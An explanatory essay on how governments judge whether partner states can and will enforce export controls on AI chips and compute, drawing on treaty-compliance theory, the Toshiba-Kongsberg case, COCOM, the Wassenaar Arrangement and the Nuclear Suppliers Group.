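# Judging whether partner states can enforce AI controls they agree to

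## What a state needs in order to enforce a control

An export control is a law that requires a company to get its government's permission, usually a licence, before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments have long used these controls to keep the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from states and groups that might build them. Many controlled goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has also controlled the specialised chips that companies use to train and run the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, in order to slow China's progress in AI.

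No government can make such a control work alone. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an estimate by the consultancy Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip could cross international borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its customer. Finished goods then travel through ports and warehouses in still other countries. A control therefore depends on partner states, meaning states that have agreed to apply it or whose cooperation it needs. A government that relies on partners has to judge whether each of them can and will enforce the rule.

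AI controls apply to chips, computing power (compute) and models. Chips are physical goods, and US rules cover both advanced chips and the servers that contain them. Compute can reach a foreign customer without any chip moving, because the customer can rent time in a distant data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs controls on dual-use exports, targeted such renting in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, this rule has required a licence for chips when the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre that supplies significant compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing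 performance", which about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach. Models are even harder to control at a border, since anyone who has the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can copy and run it. A US rule of January 2025 created a control on some weights, but the government never enforced it, and BIS removed it in the November 2026 rule.

### One server, from sale to diversion

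Suppose a manufacturer sells a server with eight controlled AI chips to a data-centre company in a trading hub whose government has agreed to keep such servers out of a certain country. Months later, a broker offers the company a good price, and the server leaves in a crate marked as ordinary office equipment. This is diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a user or use that its licence or the rules do not allow. Whether anybody stops the crate depends on a series of offices inside the hub. The Chaudfontaine Group's *A Reviewed W3H Methodology* (2026), a guide by European officials, academics and industry specialists for states building trade control systems, describes most of them.

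A state first needs a legal basis for enforcement. The server came from abroad, so sending it on is a re-export, and a statute written with the hub's own manufacturers in mind may not cover it. The broker may arrange the sale between two other parties without ever handling the server, and in a state without controls on brokering he may commit no offence. The Chaudfontaine Group therefore recommends that the law cover re-export, brokering, technical assistance and transit as well as exports.

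Officials must also be able to show that a particular server is a controlled item. They need a control list with technical specifications and a procedure for changing it quickly, because chip designers release new products faster than most parliaments amend laws. A catch-all control fills some of the gaps by requiring a licence for unlisted items when the exporter knows of a forbidden end use or officials have told the exporter of one.

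An honest reseller would now apply for a licence. The licensing officer has to check the seller's classification of the server, which takes engineering knowledge, and then examine the buyer closely. An odd shipping route is a warning sign, and so is a distributor in a free trade zone with little trace in public records. Some governments keep the technical skill outside the ministry. In South Korea, for example, an outside agency decides whether an item is strategic.

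The broker in this story does not apply for a licence, so the next people who could notice are customs officers. They receive a declaration with a tariff code, a value and a consignee. Tariff codes are separate from control lists, and a controlled product can have a code close to that of a harmless one, which is why some states ask exporters of similar goods for a certificate that no licence is needed. No port can open every crate, so officers need data good enough to pick out the suspicious ones. A record of the server's serial number would help them recognise what they find.

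Customs officers have less information to act on when a server is only changing ships in a hub. In transshipment, goods pass through a third country on the way to their destination and may never formally enter the hub's market. Customs therefore needs an explicit power to stop and open them. Using that power causes delays, which hurt a port that competes on speed.

The exporting state can also carry out an end-use check, which is a visit or inquiry to confirm that the server is where the buyer declared and that the buyer uses it as declared. To enter a data centre, foreign inspectors need the cooperation of the hub's authorities, and often a clause in the buyer's original end-user certificate that permits the visit. A successful visit shows only that the server was there on that day.

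If the inspectors find an empty rack, the case passes to investigators, who have to trace payments, shell companies and freight records, usually with help from other countries. Prosecutors then need to explain to a court what the machine was and, in many legal systems, prove that the broker knew where it was going. The Chaudfontaine Group therefore recommends specialised prosecutors, along with penalties that range from loss of a licence and fines to prison. Fines smaller than the profit on a single crate would not deter brokers.

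Diversion can also happen without moving the server, if the data-centre company rents out the compute to a forbidden customer. BIS now requires a licence for this kind of change of use after export if the volume is above its threshold, but port officers would not see the change. The evidence is in customer contracts, ownership records and usage logs, so a state with excellent customs controls may be unprepared to detect it.

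### Authority, capacity and will

A partner can fail at any of these links for different reasons. It may lack legal authority, such as a power over re-exports. It may have the law but lack enforcement capacity, meaning the staff, data, customs powers, investigators and courts it needs to detect, stop and punish violations. Broader definitions of capacity include laws, but it helps to treat them separately because a legislature can pass a statute in weeks, while a customs service may need years to learn how to apply it. Or the state may lack the will to use its capacity when doing so would hurt its trade, revenue or foreign relations.

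Of these, legal authority is the easiest for an outsider to assess, because laws are public. CSIS compared the statutes of several US allies and found that they often have no equivalent of the stronger American tools, such as the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule. The Entity List is the BIS list of foreign parties to whom exports need a special licence, which BIS usually refuses. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to foreign-made items produced with US technology. But the allies generally did have the power to control advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on their own, so missing authority alone could not explain why they had lagged behind Washington. CSIS did not determine whether the rest was due to weak political will among the allies or poor American diplomacy.

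That uncertainty is typical. From outside, a customs service that cannot find smuggled servers looks much like one ordered not to search for them, because both produce few seizures and few trials. Capacity and will are also not fully independent, since governments choose their budgets. A licensing office with three staff may reflect poverty or a minister's preference not to learn of violations. The government being assessed holds the facts that would settle the matter (internal instructions, dropped cases, refused funding requests), and an unwilling government has good reason to blame a lack of means, since that is more acceptable than admitting indifference.

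### Can't or won't: a dispute over treaties

Scholars have argued for decades over whether states usually violate international agreements deliberately or for other reasons. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that states rarely set out to break a treaty. They attributed most apparent violations to language that honest readers can interpret differently, limits on what governments can do, and the time that social and economic changes take.

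Chayes and Chayes argue that a state's ability to comply with a treaty depends on whom the treaty is really meant to restrain. Only governments test nuclear weapons, and even the poorest can refrain from testing one in the atmosphere. But sulphur dioxide comes from power stations and cars, so a government that promises to cut emissions has to pass a law, write detailed regulations, and find the experts and money to make them effective. Chayes and Chayes point to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after it was signed, only about half of its members had fully met the simple duty to report how much of these chemicals they consumed. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help.

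Export controls resemble the sulphur case, since companies and brokers do the exporting. Chayes and Chayes drew the same parallel with nuclear supplies. Inspectors in Iraq found that its weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which were presumably as willing and able as any country to control such exports.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is generally good but argued that this tells us little. In their hypothetical example, a school district cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent, yet its orchestras play no more wrong notes at concerts than those in another district. This doesn't show that rehearsals are useless, because the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Downs and colleagues argued that states likewise mostly sign treaties that ask for little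 beyond what they would have done anyway.

The "depth" of an agreement is the distance between what it requires and what a state would do without it. In one model, two states each start with a tariff of 100 percent. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if each state can answer cheating with two periods of renewed high tariffs. As the cuts grow, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a punishment that never ends can support a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on assumptions such as how much the states care about the future, but the need for stronger enforcement in deeper agreements does not.

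Downs and colleagues described cases in which incapacity was a poor excuse. Under eleven international fisheries commissions, the worst offenders were often developed states that could have paid to monitor their fishermen's catches but saw no reason to, since other states were likely to ignore the rules too. Compliance did improve among oil tankers. From 1954 to 1978, an international limit on their discharges at sea had little effect. Regulators then required separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credited the penalty, though they granted that transparency was critical as well. The effects of the two can't really be separated in this case, because a missing tank is also far easier to spot than a night-time discharge.

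Neither Chayes and Chayes nor Downs and colleagues counted how often states fail to comply because they can't and how often because they choose not to. Chayes and Chayes thought the general level of compliance cannot be measured, and Downs and colleagues offered counterexamples without claiming they were typical. For AI chips, the 1996 reply by Downs and colleagues seems to me the more worrying argument, because a trading hub that turns away lucrative business gives up a lot, which makes the agreement deep. But private traders divert the chips, and stopping them takes the kind of domestic enforcement capacity that Chayes and Chayes had in mind.

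[Correction to the paragraph above: the sentence beginning "For AI chips" came out garbled. It should read: "For AI chips the reply of 1996 looks the more worrying: a hub that turns away a lucrative trade gives up a good deal, which makes the agreement deep."]

The two views suggest different remedies. Someone persuaded by Chayes and Chayes would ask what the partner lacks, then clarify the rules, provide trainers and money, and allow time. Someone persuaded by Downs and colleagues would ask what the partner gains by looking away, then impose a penalty that outweighs the gain. Downs and colleagues also raised the possibility of admitting fewer members, so that those who remain can hold each other to a stricter standard. BIS leans towards penalties in its November 2026 rule. It threatens countries that "tolerate evasion", a phrase that suggests unwillingness rather than inability, with import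 restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US control system.

Penalties and training both do harm when used on the wrong state. Penalties cannot supply engineers to a ministry that has none, and they may drive away a willing partner. Training an unwilling service pays for scanners that nobody switches on. Offering help first reveals a little about a partner's willingness, but an unwilling government may also gladly accept free equipment. A better test is to send a specific tip, with a serial number and a warehouse address. Acting on it takes little capacity, so a partner that repeatedly does nothing has a harder time blaming a lack of means.

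### What seizures can and cannot show

Evidence about a partner comes in three kinds. Inputs are what the state provides, such as laws, staff and scanners. Outputs are what its officials produce with them, such as inspections, seizures and convictions. Outcomes are what the control is meant to achieve, which here means less diversion. Inputs are the easiest to document but the least informative, as the Iraqi purchases from West Germany illustrate. States can also comply with an agreement without achieving the intended outcome. Chayes and Chayes noted that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

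Outputs look like the natural compromise, but they can mislead badly. Take two invented hubs that each report 30 seized shipments in a year.

| | Hub A | Hub B |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments that smugglers tried to divert | 40 | 600 |
| Shipments seized | 30 | 30 |
| Shipments that got through | 10 | 570 |
| Interception rate | 75% | 5% |
| Loss per seizure that would make smuggling unprofitable | one third of the profit on a successful shipment | 19 times that profit |

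The last row comes from comparing a smuggler's expected profit and loss. If a smuggler earns a profit G on each shipment that gets through and loses F on each one that customs seizes, and the chance of seizure is p, smuggling loses money on average once F exceeds G × (1 − p) / p. The same statutory fines could therefore deter smugglers in Hub A but have little effect on those in Hub B.

Trends in seizures are also an unreliable measure of enforcement. A rise may mean that officers have improved or that smuggling has grown, and a hub that deters smugglers well will eventually have little left to seize. A judge would also need to know the number of attempted diversions, which smugglers do not report. One way to measure diversion without relying on seizures is to check a random sample of the goods. If inspectors choose 200 licensed servers at random and cannot account for 20 of them, then roughly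 one in ten licensed servers is missing. The sample does not cover servers that entered the country without a licence.

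## From COCOM to the Wassenaar Arrangement

Western governments had to judge one another's enforcement long before there were AI chips to control. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), an informal body associated with NATO, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and China. Its 17 members closed it in 1994, and all of them then helped to found the Wassenaar Arrangement, a larger and looser group that maintains the main international list of dual-use goods. Wassenaar's members include Russia, and they cannot veto one another's sales, as COCOM members could with sales to the Soviet Union.

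### COCOM's veto and its blind spot

According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the report of a US expert panel, COCOM kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members decided by consensus on changes to the lists, the choice of target countries and individual sales, so any member could block a proposal. A government that wanted to license the export of one of the more sensitive industrial goods to the Soviet bloc first had to submit the case to the committee in Paris.

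National governments handled everything else. Each issued its own licences, ran its own customs service and prosecuted its own companies. The committee saw only the cases that governments sent it, and governments knew only what exporters told them, so an exporter who lied about a machine's specifications could get past both.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the best-known case of such a lie, the Soviet Union wanted machine tools that could cut smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter and harder to track. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) traces the deal to Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections. Tekmashimport approached a small Japanese trading company, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation.

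COCOM members had banned sales to the bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes of movement. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. The company told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that they were a simpler two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled the cutting and told Norway's trade ministry that the computers were for less capable machines. Both ministries approved the exports. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, with five axes, disguised as drilling machines.

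Neither ministry discovered the fraud. In one account, an employee of the Japanese trading company tried to blackmail his colleagues and then informed COCOM. In another, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, mainly reflecting how little anyone knew about the actual cost.

Members of the US Congress proposed mandatory sanctions on both companies, and one member smashed a Toshiba radio in public. In September 1987, President Ronald Reagan mainly blamed weak national control systems, which he said allied governments had a duty to fix (Reagan Library, 1987). In a paper the CIA later released, administration officials argued that mandatory sanctions would leave no room to weigh the damage to American interests, and that flexibility was more likely to bring lasting improvements. The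 Christian Science Monitor reported in March 1988 that Congress would soon vote on sanctions, while the administration quietly pressed Tokyo for further reforms. Japan had rewritten its law while the bills were pending, so the threat of sanctions may have helped even though the White House opposed imposing them.

### What Japan changed

Japan's legal authority to enforce COCOM's controls had been doubtful for years. The Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that reviewed the Japanese system nearly three years after the scandal, traced the doubt to a 1969 trade fair. The organisers wanted to show almost 3,000 items in Peking and Shanghai, and MITI refused permission for 19 of them on COCOM grounds. The Tokyo District Court ruled the refusal illegal because the law allowed export restrictions only for economic reasons. MITI kept applying COCOM's rules anyway, and exporters rarely objected. In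 1987 the legislature gave the ministry power to restrict exports for the sake of international peace and security.

It also raised the penalties. The maximum export ban rose from one year to three, the maximum prison term from three years to five, and the maximum fine from three times the value of the shipment to five times. Prosecutors could now charge people for attempted diversions as well as completed ones. If an illegal sale brought a profit of one fifth of its price, smuggling would lose money on average once the chance of receiving the maximum fine passed about 6 percent under the old limit and about 4 percent under the new one. Both thresholds are low, so the main weakness was probably that few violators expected to be caught.

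MITI therefore increased its staff for export licensing and strategic trade from 40 to 103 within about a year, while the government was strictly limiting new posts. A new council examined the most sensitive applications, and ministers and police officials began to meet on export cases. Exporters had to submit the original sales contract, and nearly 2,200 companies set up internal compliance programmes. But Japan still processed more than 320,000 licence applications for goods in 1989, or roughly 3,100 for each of the 103 officials. Only about 2,000 of these were for COCOM's target countries, and MITI screened those twice.

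Before the Toshiba Machine scandal, Japan had publicly prosecuted at most three export control cases in 35 years. In the next three years, at least five cases besides Toshiba Machine's ended in criminal penalties. In one of them, over hafnium wire carried to East Germany, the police started the investigation and then went to MITI, reversing the usual order. Prosecutions measure enforcement activity rather than its effect, and these may partly reflect a government eager to show results to Washington. But violations had presumably occurred before 1987 too, so the jump suggests that officials had started looking for them.

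Japan's export controls still had two weaknesses. Japan had no formal control over re-exports because it objected on principle to applying national laws abroad, although MITI sometimes made exporters write re-export limits into their contracts. American officials also complained to The Christian Science Monitor that MITI, whose main job was to promote trade, still dominated enforcement. Norway had a similar conflict of interest. It closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager, but according to King's College London, the firm's links to the state made investigators reluctant to look further.

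### Members grade themselves

The scandal also led COCOM's members to look at each other's enforcement. In January 1988 they set up a working group to define a "common standard level of effective protection". The group drew up the elements of an effective licensing and enforcement system, and each member then assessed its own system against them in writing. The group read these assessments and summarised the main areas for improvement. In June 1990 the members promised to comply with every element by April 1991.

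The governments under review supplied the evidence, and the reviewers were other members with their own systems to defend. Members also insisted that their measures had to be equally effective but not identical. That was sensible, since their legal systems differed, but the National Academies panel pointed out that it made specific deficiencies hard to identify, because judgments of effectiveness are subjective.

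American officials avoided making that judgment too. US law required the president to certify allies whose controls met certain standards, after which exporters could ship them most goods without restriction. By the time of the panel's report, the executive branch had not certified any country. One likely reason is that publicly listing the certified allies would also have revealed which ones had failed to meet the standards.

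In return for better enforcement, COCOM members planned to let most controlled goods move among themselves without licences. This made each member's controls matter more to the rest, because once a machine could move freely from one member to another, the second member's officials might be the only ones who could stop it from going on to Moscow. A Commerce Department official warned in Dow Jones' *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products* (1988) that Washington would be in difficulty unless enforcement inside the licence-free zone improved. Members eventually chose a scheme, devised by the United States and Canada, that kept a paper trail between exporter and importer but removed most government involvement. Washington wanted to keep some items out of the scheme until every member met the common standard. The others agreed in principle, but each wanted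 to draw up its own list of exceptions.

### Deals with non-members

Newly industrialising countries could increasingly make or resell the same goods, so COCOM asked them to issue import certificates and verify deliveries, control re-exports of goods from COCOM countries, control their own exports of listed goods, cooperate with checks before and after shipment, and help with enforcement, including in free-trade zones. This was more demanding than adopting a matching control list, because much of it concerned what officials did.

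In return, the United States offered easier licensing under section 5(k) of its Export Administration Act, granting the benefits in stages as a country made progress. By late 1990 Finland and Switzerland had every benefit except the newest, a licence for trade among COCOM members. South Korea had signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989, and the country was still waiting for its first benefits. Singapore had received two benefits in October 1987, but neither was among the few that the panel thought had significant value.

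The other COCOM members weakened the incentive to cooperate. Most of them rarely restricted sales of dual-use goods to countries outside the bloc, so a government that refused could often buy similar goods from Europe. Some were also uneasy about asking other countries to enforce COCOM's rules. American negotiators largely overlooked the allies' lack of effort, partly because they doubted the allies would insist on all five elements.

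The National Academies panel also proposed a stricter rule for civilian sales to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, under which buyers of certain items would have to accept visits, some unannounced, to confirm how the items were used. The inspectors could come from national agencies, a joint body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the exporter, or private firms certified by COCOM.

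### What Wassenaar members agree to

COCOM's target, the Soviet Union, collapsed at the end of 1991. COCOM's members closed it on 31 March 1994, and the next year they admitted Russia, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia to the talks on a successor. The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 with 33 members and now has 42.

| | COCOM in the late 1980s | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
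| Members | 17 Western allies | 42 states, including Russia and India |
| Target | Soviet bloc and China | No state or group of states |
| Changes to the lists | By consensus, with a full review every four years | By consensus, normally once a year |
| Decision on a sensitive sale | Exporting government, if no other member objects | Exporting government alone |
| Check on members' enforcement | Self-assessment, reviewed by a working group | None after admission |

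The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) set out the admission criteria. Members consider whether an applicant produces or exports arms or industrial equipment, whether it uses the Wassenaar lists as a reference for its own controls, whether it follows the main non-proliferation treaties and regimes, and whether it has "fully effective export controls". Admission requires consensus. A 2014 guide encourages applicants to describe their laws on transit, re-export and brokering, their penalties, their investigating agencies and their role as a transshipment country. These are good questions, but applicants supply the answers, and each member judges them at its own discretion. All current members except India joined before the guide existed.

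A state that joins the Wassenaar Arrangement agrees to control everything on its munitions and dual-use lists. Experts review the lists each year, and every member must consent to changes. The dual-use list has a "sensitive" section, which includes a "very sensitive" subsection. Members promise "extreme vigilance" for items in that subsection, according to their own national criteria.

Members also exchange information about sales to non-members. A member that refuses a licence for an item on the sensitive list should tell the others within 60 days, giving the item, the quantity, the buyer and the reason. For less sensitive goods, members report refusals in summary form twice a year. Another member may still approve an essentially identical sale, provided it informs the others within 60 days. Wassenaar therefore allows members to undercut each other's refusals, but lets the other governments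 see when this happens. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group formed in 1987 to limit exports of missile technology, had agreed not to undercut each other's refusals.

Each government in the Wassenaar Arrangement has "sole responsibility" for its export decisions, and no one checks how well it enforces them. The founding rules provide for an annual plenary meeting, working groups and a small secretariat in Vienna, but give none of them power to examine a member's customs service or courts. Licensing and enforcement officers from member states meet to compare experiences. Members have also adopted best-practice papers, including one on enforcement, and apply them through their own laws and policies. A guide to end-use controls suggests that licensing officers consider whether the importing country can enforce export controls, but lists this as optional. It describes visits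 to the buyer after delivery as voluntary and impossible to enforce.

### One list, many kinds of enforcement

Members treat the list differently. In a footnote to the founding rules, Russia and Ukraine describe the dual-use list as a reference for selecting which goods to control. France had the same reservation until 2009. Even members that put the list directly into law have to decide whether a particular product fits an entry, and no Wassenaar body settles disagreements. The Toshiba case depended on the number of axes on a machine, which is about as clear a criterion as a control list can offer, but many entries are harder to apply. The National Academies panel recorded a British complaint that COCOM's lists had been difficult to understand and even harder to implement.

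Members' guidance calls for "proportionate and dissuasive" penalties but sets no minimum, so the same false declaration can bring prison in one country and a modest fine in another. The common control list does not affect penalties or the odds of getting caught, and a smuggler who can choose where to export from will compare countries on both.

The list also changes slowly. Adding an item can take up to three years, and according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022), members held no plenary between 2019 and late 2022 because of the pandemic. In the meantime, members that want to control a new technology must act alone, and their lists increasingly differ.

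Russia can keep an item off the Wassenaar control list indefinitely. Kevin Wolf, a former senior US export control official, and the researcher Emily Weinstein argued in *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed* (2023) that Russia's membership had stymied progress. They pointed to the December 2022 plenary, which failed to agree on significant proposals from allied members. The other members cannot remove Russia, because the rules contain no procedure for expulsion and creating one would need Russia's consent. Notices of refused licences go to every member, so on paper Russia is entitled to them too. The duty to report covers only sales to non-members, so members need not report refusals to Russian buyers.

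Wolf and Weinstein also wrote that most members' laws outside the United States allowed little more than controls on the items that the regimes listed. That now looks too strong, since the Netherlands and Japan independently added controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023. But the CSIS survey of allied laws supports their broader point that these laws gave governments little authority to aim controls at particular buyers or countries. EU states, for example, had no list of forbidden buyers under ordinary export control law and had to rely on sanctions law.

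### Wassenaar minus one

Since 2024, a group of members has worked around the veto. When Russia blocks a control they have discussed, they adopt it in their own national laws. Officials call this "Wassenaar minus one". CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* lists national controls that France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway, among others, introduced or updated in 2024, many of them on quantum computers and advanced chips.

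In September 2024 BIS added an incentive for partner countries by creating a licence exception that lets exporters send certain items without a licence to countries that have an equivalent control. Initially, 11 countries qualified for at least some of 24 technologies. Covington's *U.S. Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) explains that BIS could not use its usual chart of licence requirements by country because partners were adopting the controls unevenly. BIS instead has to track which country controls which item.

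The 2024 exception repeats the old COCOM bargain of free trade in return for common controls, but with an easier test. In its 1980s deals with non-members, the United States asked for help with inspections and free-trade zones. The 2024 exception tests technical compliance, meaning that the required law exists on paper, so a government can pass by publishing an equivalent rule even if it has no one to enforce it. This may be a reasonable shortcut for the close allies that qualified first, but it would be a poor test for a transshipment hub.

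The European Union has a further problem because goods move freely among its members. In 2024 Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice president of the European Commission, warned that an item controlled in one member state could leave the EU through another that might not control it adequately. The Commission wanted a common way to adopt controls that Russia had blocked. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2026 yearbook, reports that Russia vetoed several additions to the Wassenaar list in 2025, and that the EU and a growing number of states then adopted controls on items discussed in the Arrangement.

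### The 2025 plenary and the proposals for reform

Wassenaar has kept working on less contentious matters. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), members updated entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. None of the entries the chair singled out concerned AI chips or quantum computers. Members also compared their licensing and enforcement actions and reviewed membership applications. They planned their next plenary for December 2026, the arrangement's thirtieth year.

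*Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, called for a new COCOM with effective enforcement. Wolf and Weinstein proposed keeping Wassenaar and adding a fifth export control regime to the existing four. Their ten standards for its future members include civil and criminal penalties, adequate resources, shared enforcement intelligence and fewer restrictions on trade among countries that meet the standards. They saw the coordination against Russia after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a model that governments should write into law before the urgency faded.

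Wolf and Weinstein's list covers authority and capacity well, and it resembles COCOM's common standard of 1988. They also leave the same gap by not saying who would decide whether a country meets the standards. If members grade themselves again, they will have the same reasons to be generous, and governments that gain freer trade by passing will have another.

CSIS was sceptical of a new regime because European governments worry that it would openly target China, which could retaliate against their companies. Many countries also rely on the Wassenaar lists in their own laws, so dissolving the arrangement could disrupt their existing controls. CSIS reported that experts preferred licence exceptions for countries with equivalent controls, because governments can extend these exceptions gradually and without a treaty.

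### The case for a loose regime

Supporters of Wassenaar point to how widely its definitions have spread. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel are not members but have adopted similar controls. György Molnár, who heads the secretariat, called the lists "a public good" in a speech to parties to the Arms Trade Treaty. He said that any country may use them and that the arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 non-members (Molnár 2026, *General Debate Statement*). Common lists also help governments work together, because an officer in one country can warn a colleague in another about a listed item and both will know which item is meant.

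A stricter regime would probably have fewer members, as Downs and colleagues would expect of a deep agreement. CSIS estimated that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce stringent controls, while nearly 150 have weak oversight. Diverted goods are likely to pass through the countries with weak oversight, which a strict regime would leave out. Those countries can at least start from Wassenaar's lists, since customs officers cannot enforce a control on goods that their law does not define.

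This is a good argument for keeping the Wassenaar lists, but a partner's use of them is weak evidence that it enforces them. Governments can copy a list with little effort, and some may do so mainly to look respectable to suppliers. A partner's refusal to use the lists, however, would be a bad sign.

The argument for keeping Russia in the Wassenaar Arrangement is weaker now that other members routinely work around it. But expelling Russia would take a fight that might drive away other members, and SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle any existing regime. Russia also has little reason to leave, since membership gives it international standing and a veto over controls that might hurt it.

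## Nuclear suppliers, the Khan network and Resolution 1540

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) decides by consensus, as Wassenaar does, but it examines candidates more closely before admitting them. Seven governments, among them the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device using technology it had received for peaceful purposes. The group now has 48 members and two sets of export guidelines. The first, from 1978, covers goods made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Members added the second, for dual-use goods, in 1992, after Iraq had bought uncontrolled goods and used them to make controlled ones itself.

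### Five factors and a unanimous decision

The Nuclear Suppliers Group explains its entry rules in a paper reproduced in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Members weigh five factors. A candidate should be able to supply listed goods or lie on their transit routes. It should act in line with the group's guidelines and have a legally based export control system in force. It should belong to, and fully comply with, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, or an equivalent treaty. Finally, it should support wider efforts against weapons of mass destruction.

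Only one of the five, the export control system, concerns enforcement directly. A statute could satisfy it on paper, but in practice members look further. According to *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy* (Hibbs 2016), the group usually stays in contact with a candidate for a period, evaluates its export controls and expects it to demonstrate sufficient capacity. Some candidates have had to take particular steps that amounted to conditions of entry.

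The group considers these factors, but a candidate need not meet any particular one. Members admitted China in 2004 even though they worried that it lacked either the commitment or the capacity for effective controls, since Chinese entities had supplied sensitive nuclear technology to countries suspected of seeking weapons. There is a reasonable case for such leniency. Hibbs cites one member's 2011 estimate that 110 countries could supply the dual-use goods on the list, and that more than half of them were outside the group. A big supplier with doubtful controls may do less harm as a member, since the others can at least share intelligence with it and complain to it.

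After a state joins the Nuclear Suppliers Group, scrutiny of it mostly ends, and nobody inspects its customs service. The group's *NSG FAQ* explains that each government applies the guidelines through its own laws and makes its own licensing decisions. The group has no secretariat or general budget, and Japan's mission in Vienna handles the paperwork. Members tell one another when they refuse a dual-use export, and another member should not approve the same sale without first consulting the government that refused it. This rule is stronger than Wassenaar's, which lets a member approve first and inform the others afterwards. Licensing and enforcement experts also meet once a year to discuss good practice.

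States outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group get even less attention. Any state can write to the IAEA to declare that it will follow the group's guidelines, and the group's website lists those that have. The group does not actively verify these declarations, which carry no privileges.

In 2005 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that they should ship nuclear equipment only to states with effective export controls, and should take those controls into account when licensing dual-use goods. Licensing officers are therefore meant to consider a partner's enforcement with every application, which is more often than any admission procedure would require. But the group makes no collective licensing decisions, so two members can reach opposite conclusions about the same country.

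Some members have also bent the rules. Hibbs writes that in the 1980s a few Western European democracies legally shielded companies from prosecution for exporting sensitive nuclear dual-use goods without genuine assurances about their use. Since the late 1990s, many members have believed that a few powerful ones were breaking the rule that members may supply a buyer without nuclear weapons only if all its nuclear activities are under IAEA inspection. The longest-running dispute concerns power reactors that China has built at Chashma in Pakistan. China says it agreed to supply them before it joined the group.

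### India inside the rules and outside the group

For years India could not buy nuclear equipment from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it had nuclear weapons and had never signed the NPT. In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised to change that and "work with friends and allies to adjust international regimes", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India had passed a law against trafficking in weapons of mass destruction and related goods the month before.

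On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its full-inspection rule. The group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) records what India offered in return. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and keep enrichment technology from states that lacked it. It would also set up export controls "capable of effectively controlling" listed goods and adjust its lists to match the group's.

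Those last two promises concern enforcement, and the waiver provides no way to test them. Members merely "have taken note" of India's steps. They must report their own approved sales to India, and the chair consults India about changes to the guidelines. If a member sees a problem, the group meets to discuss it. IAEA inspectors can check the civilian reactors, but no one has a mandate to visit an Indian port or licensing office.

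Politics played a large part in the 2008 exemption for India. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* describes American pressure for the exemption and the reluctance of some members. India's prime minister said the decision recognized his country's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials" (Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*). Hibbs gives this claim some support, noting that doubts about India arose from its long hostility to multilateral nuclear controls, which it had regarded as neocolonial, and not from any exports of listed goods to states seeking weapons.

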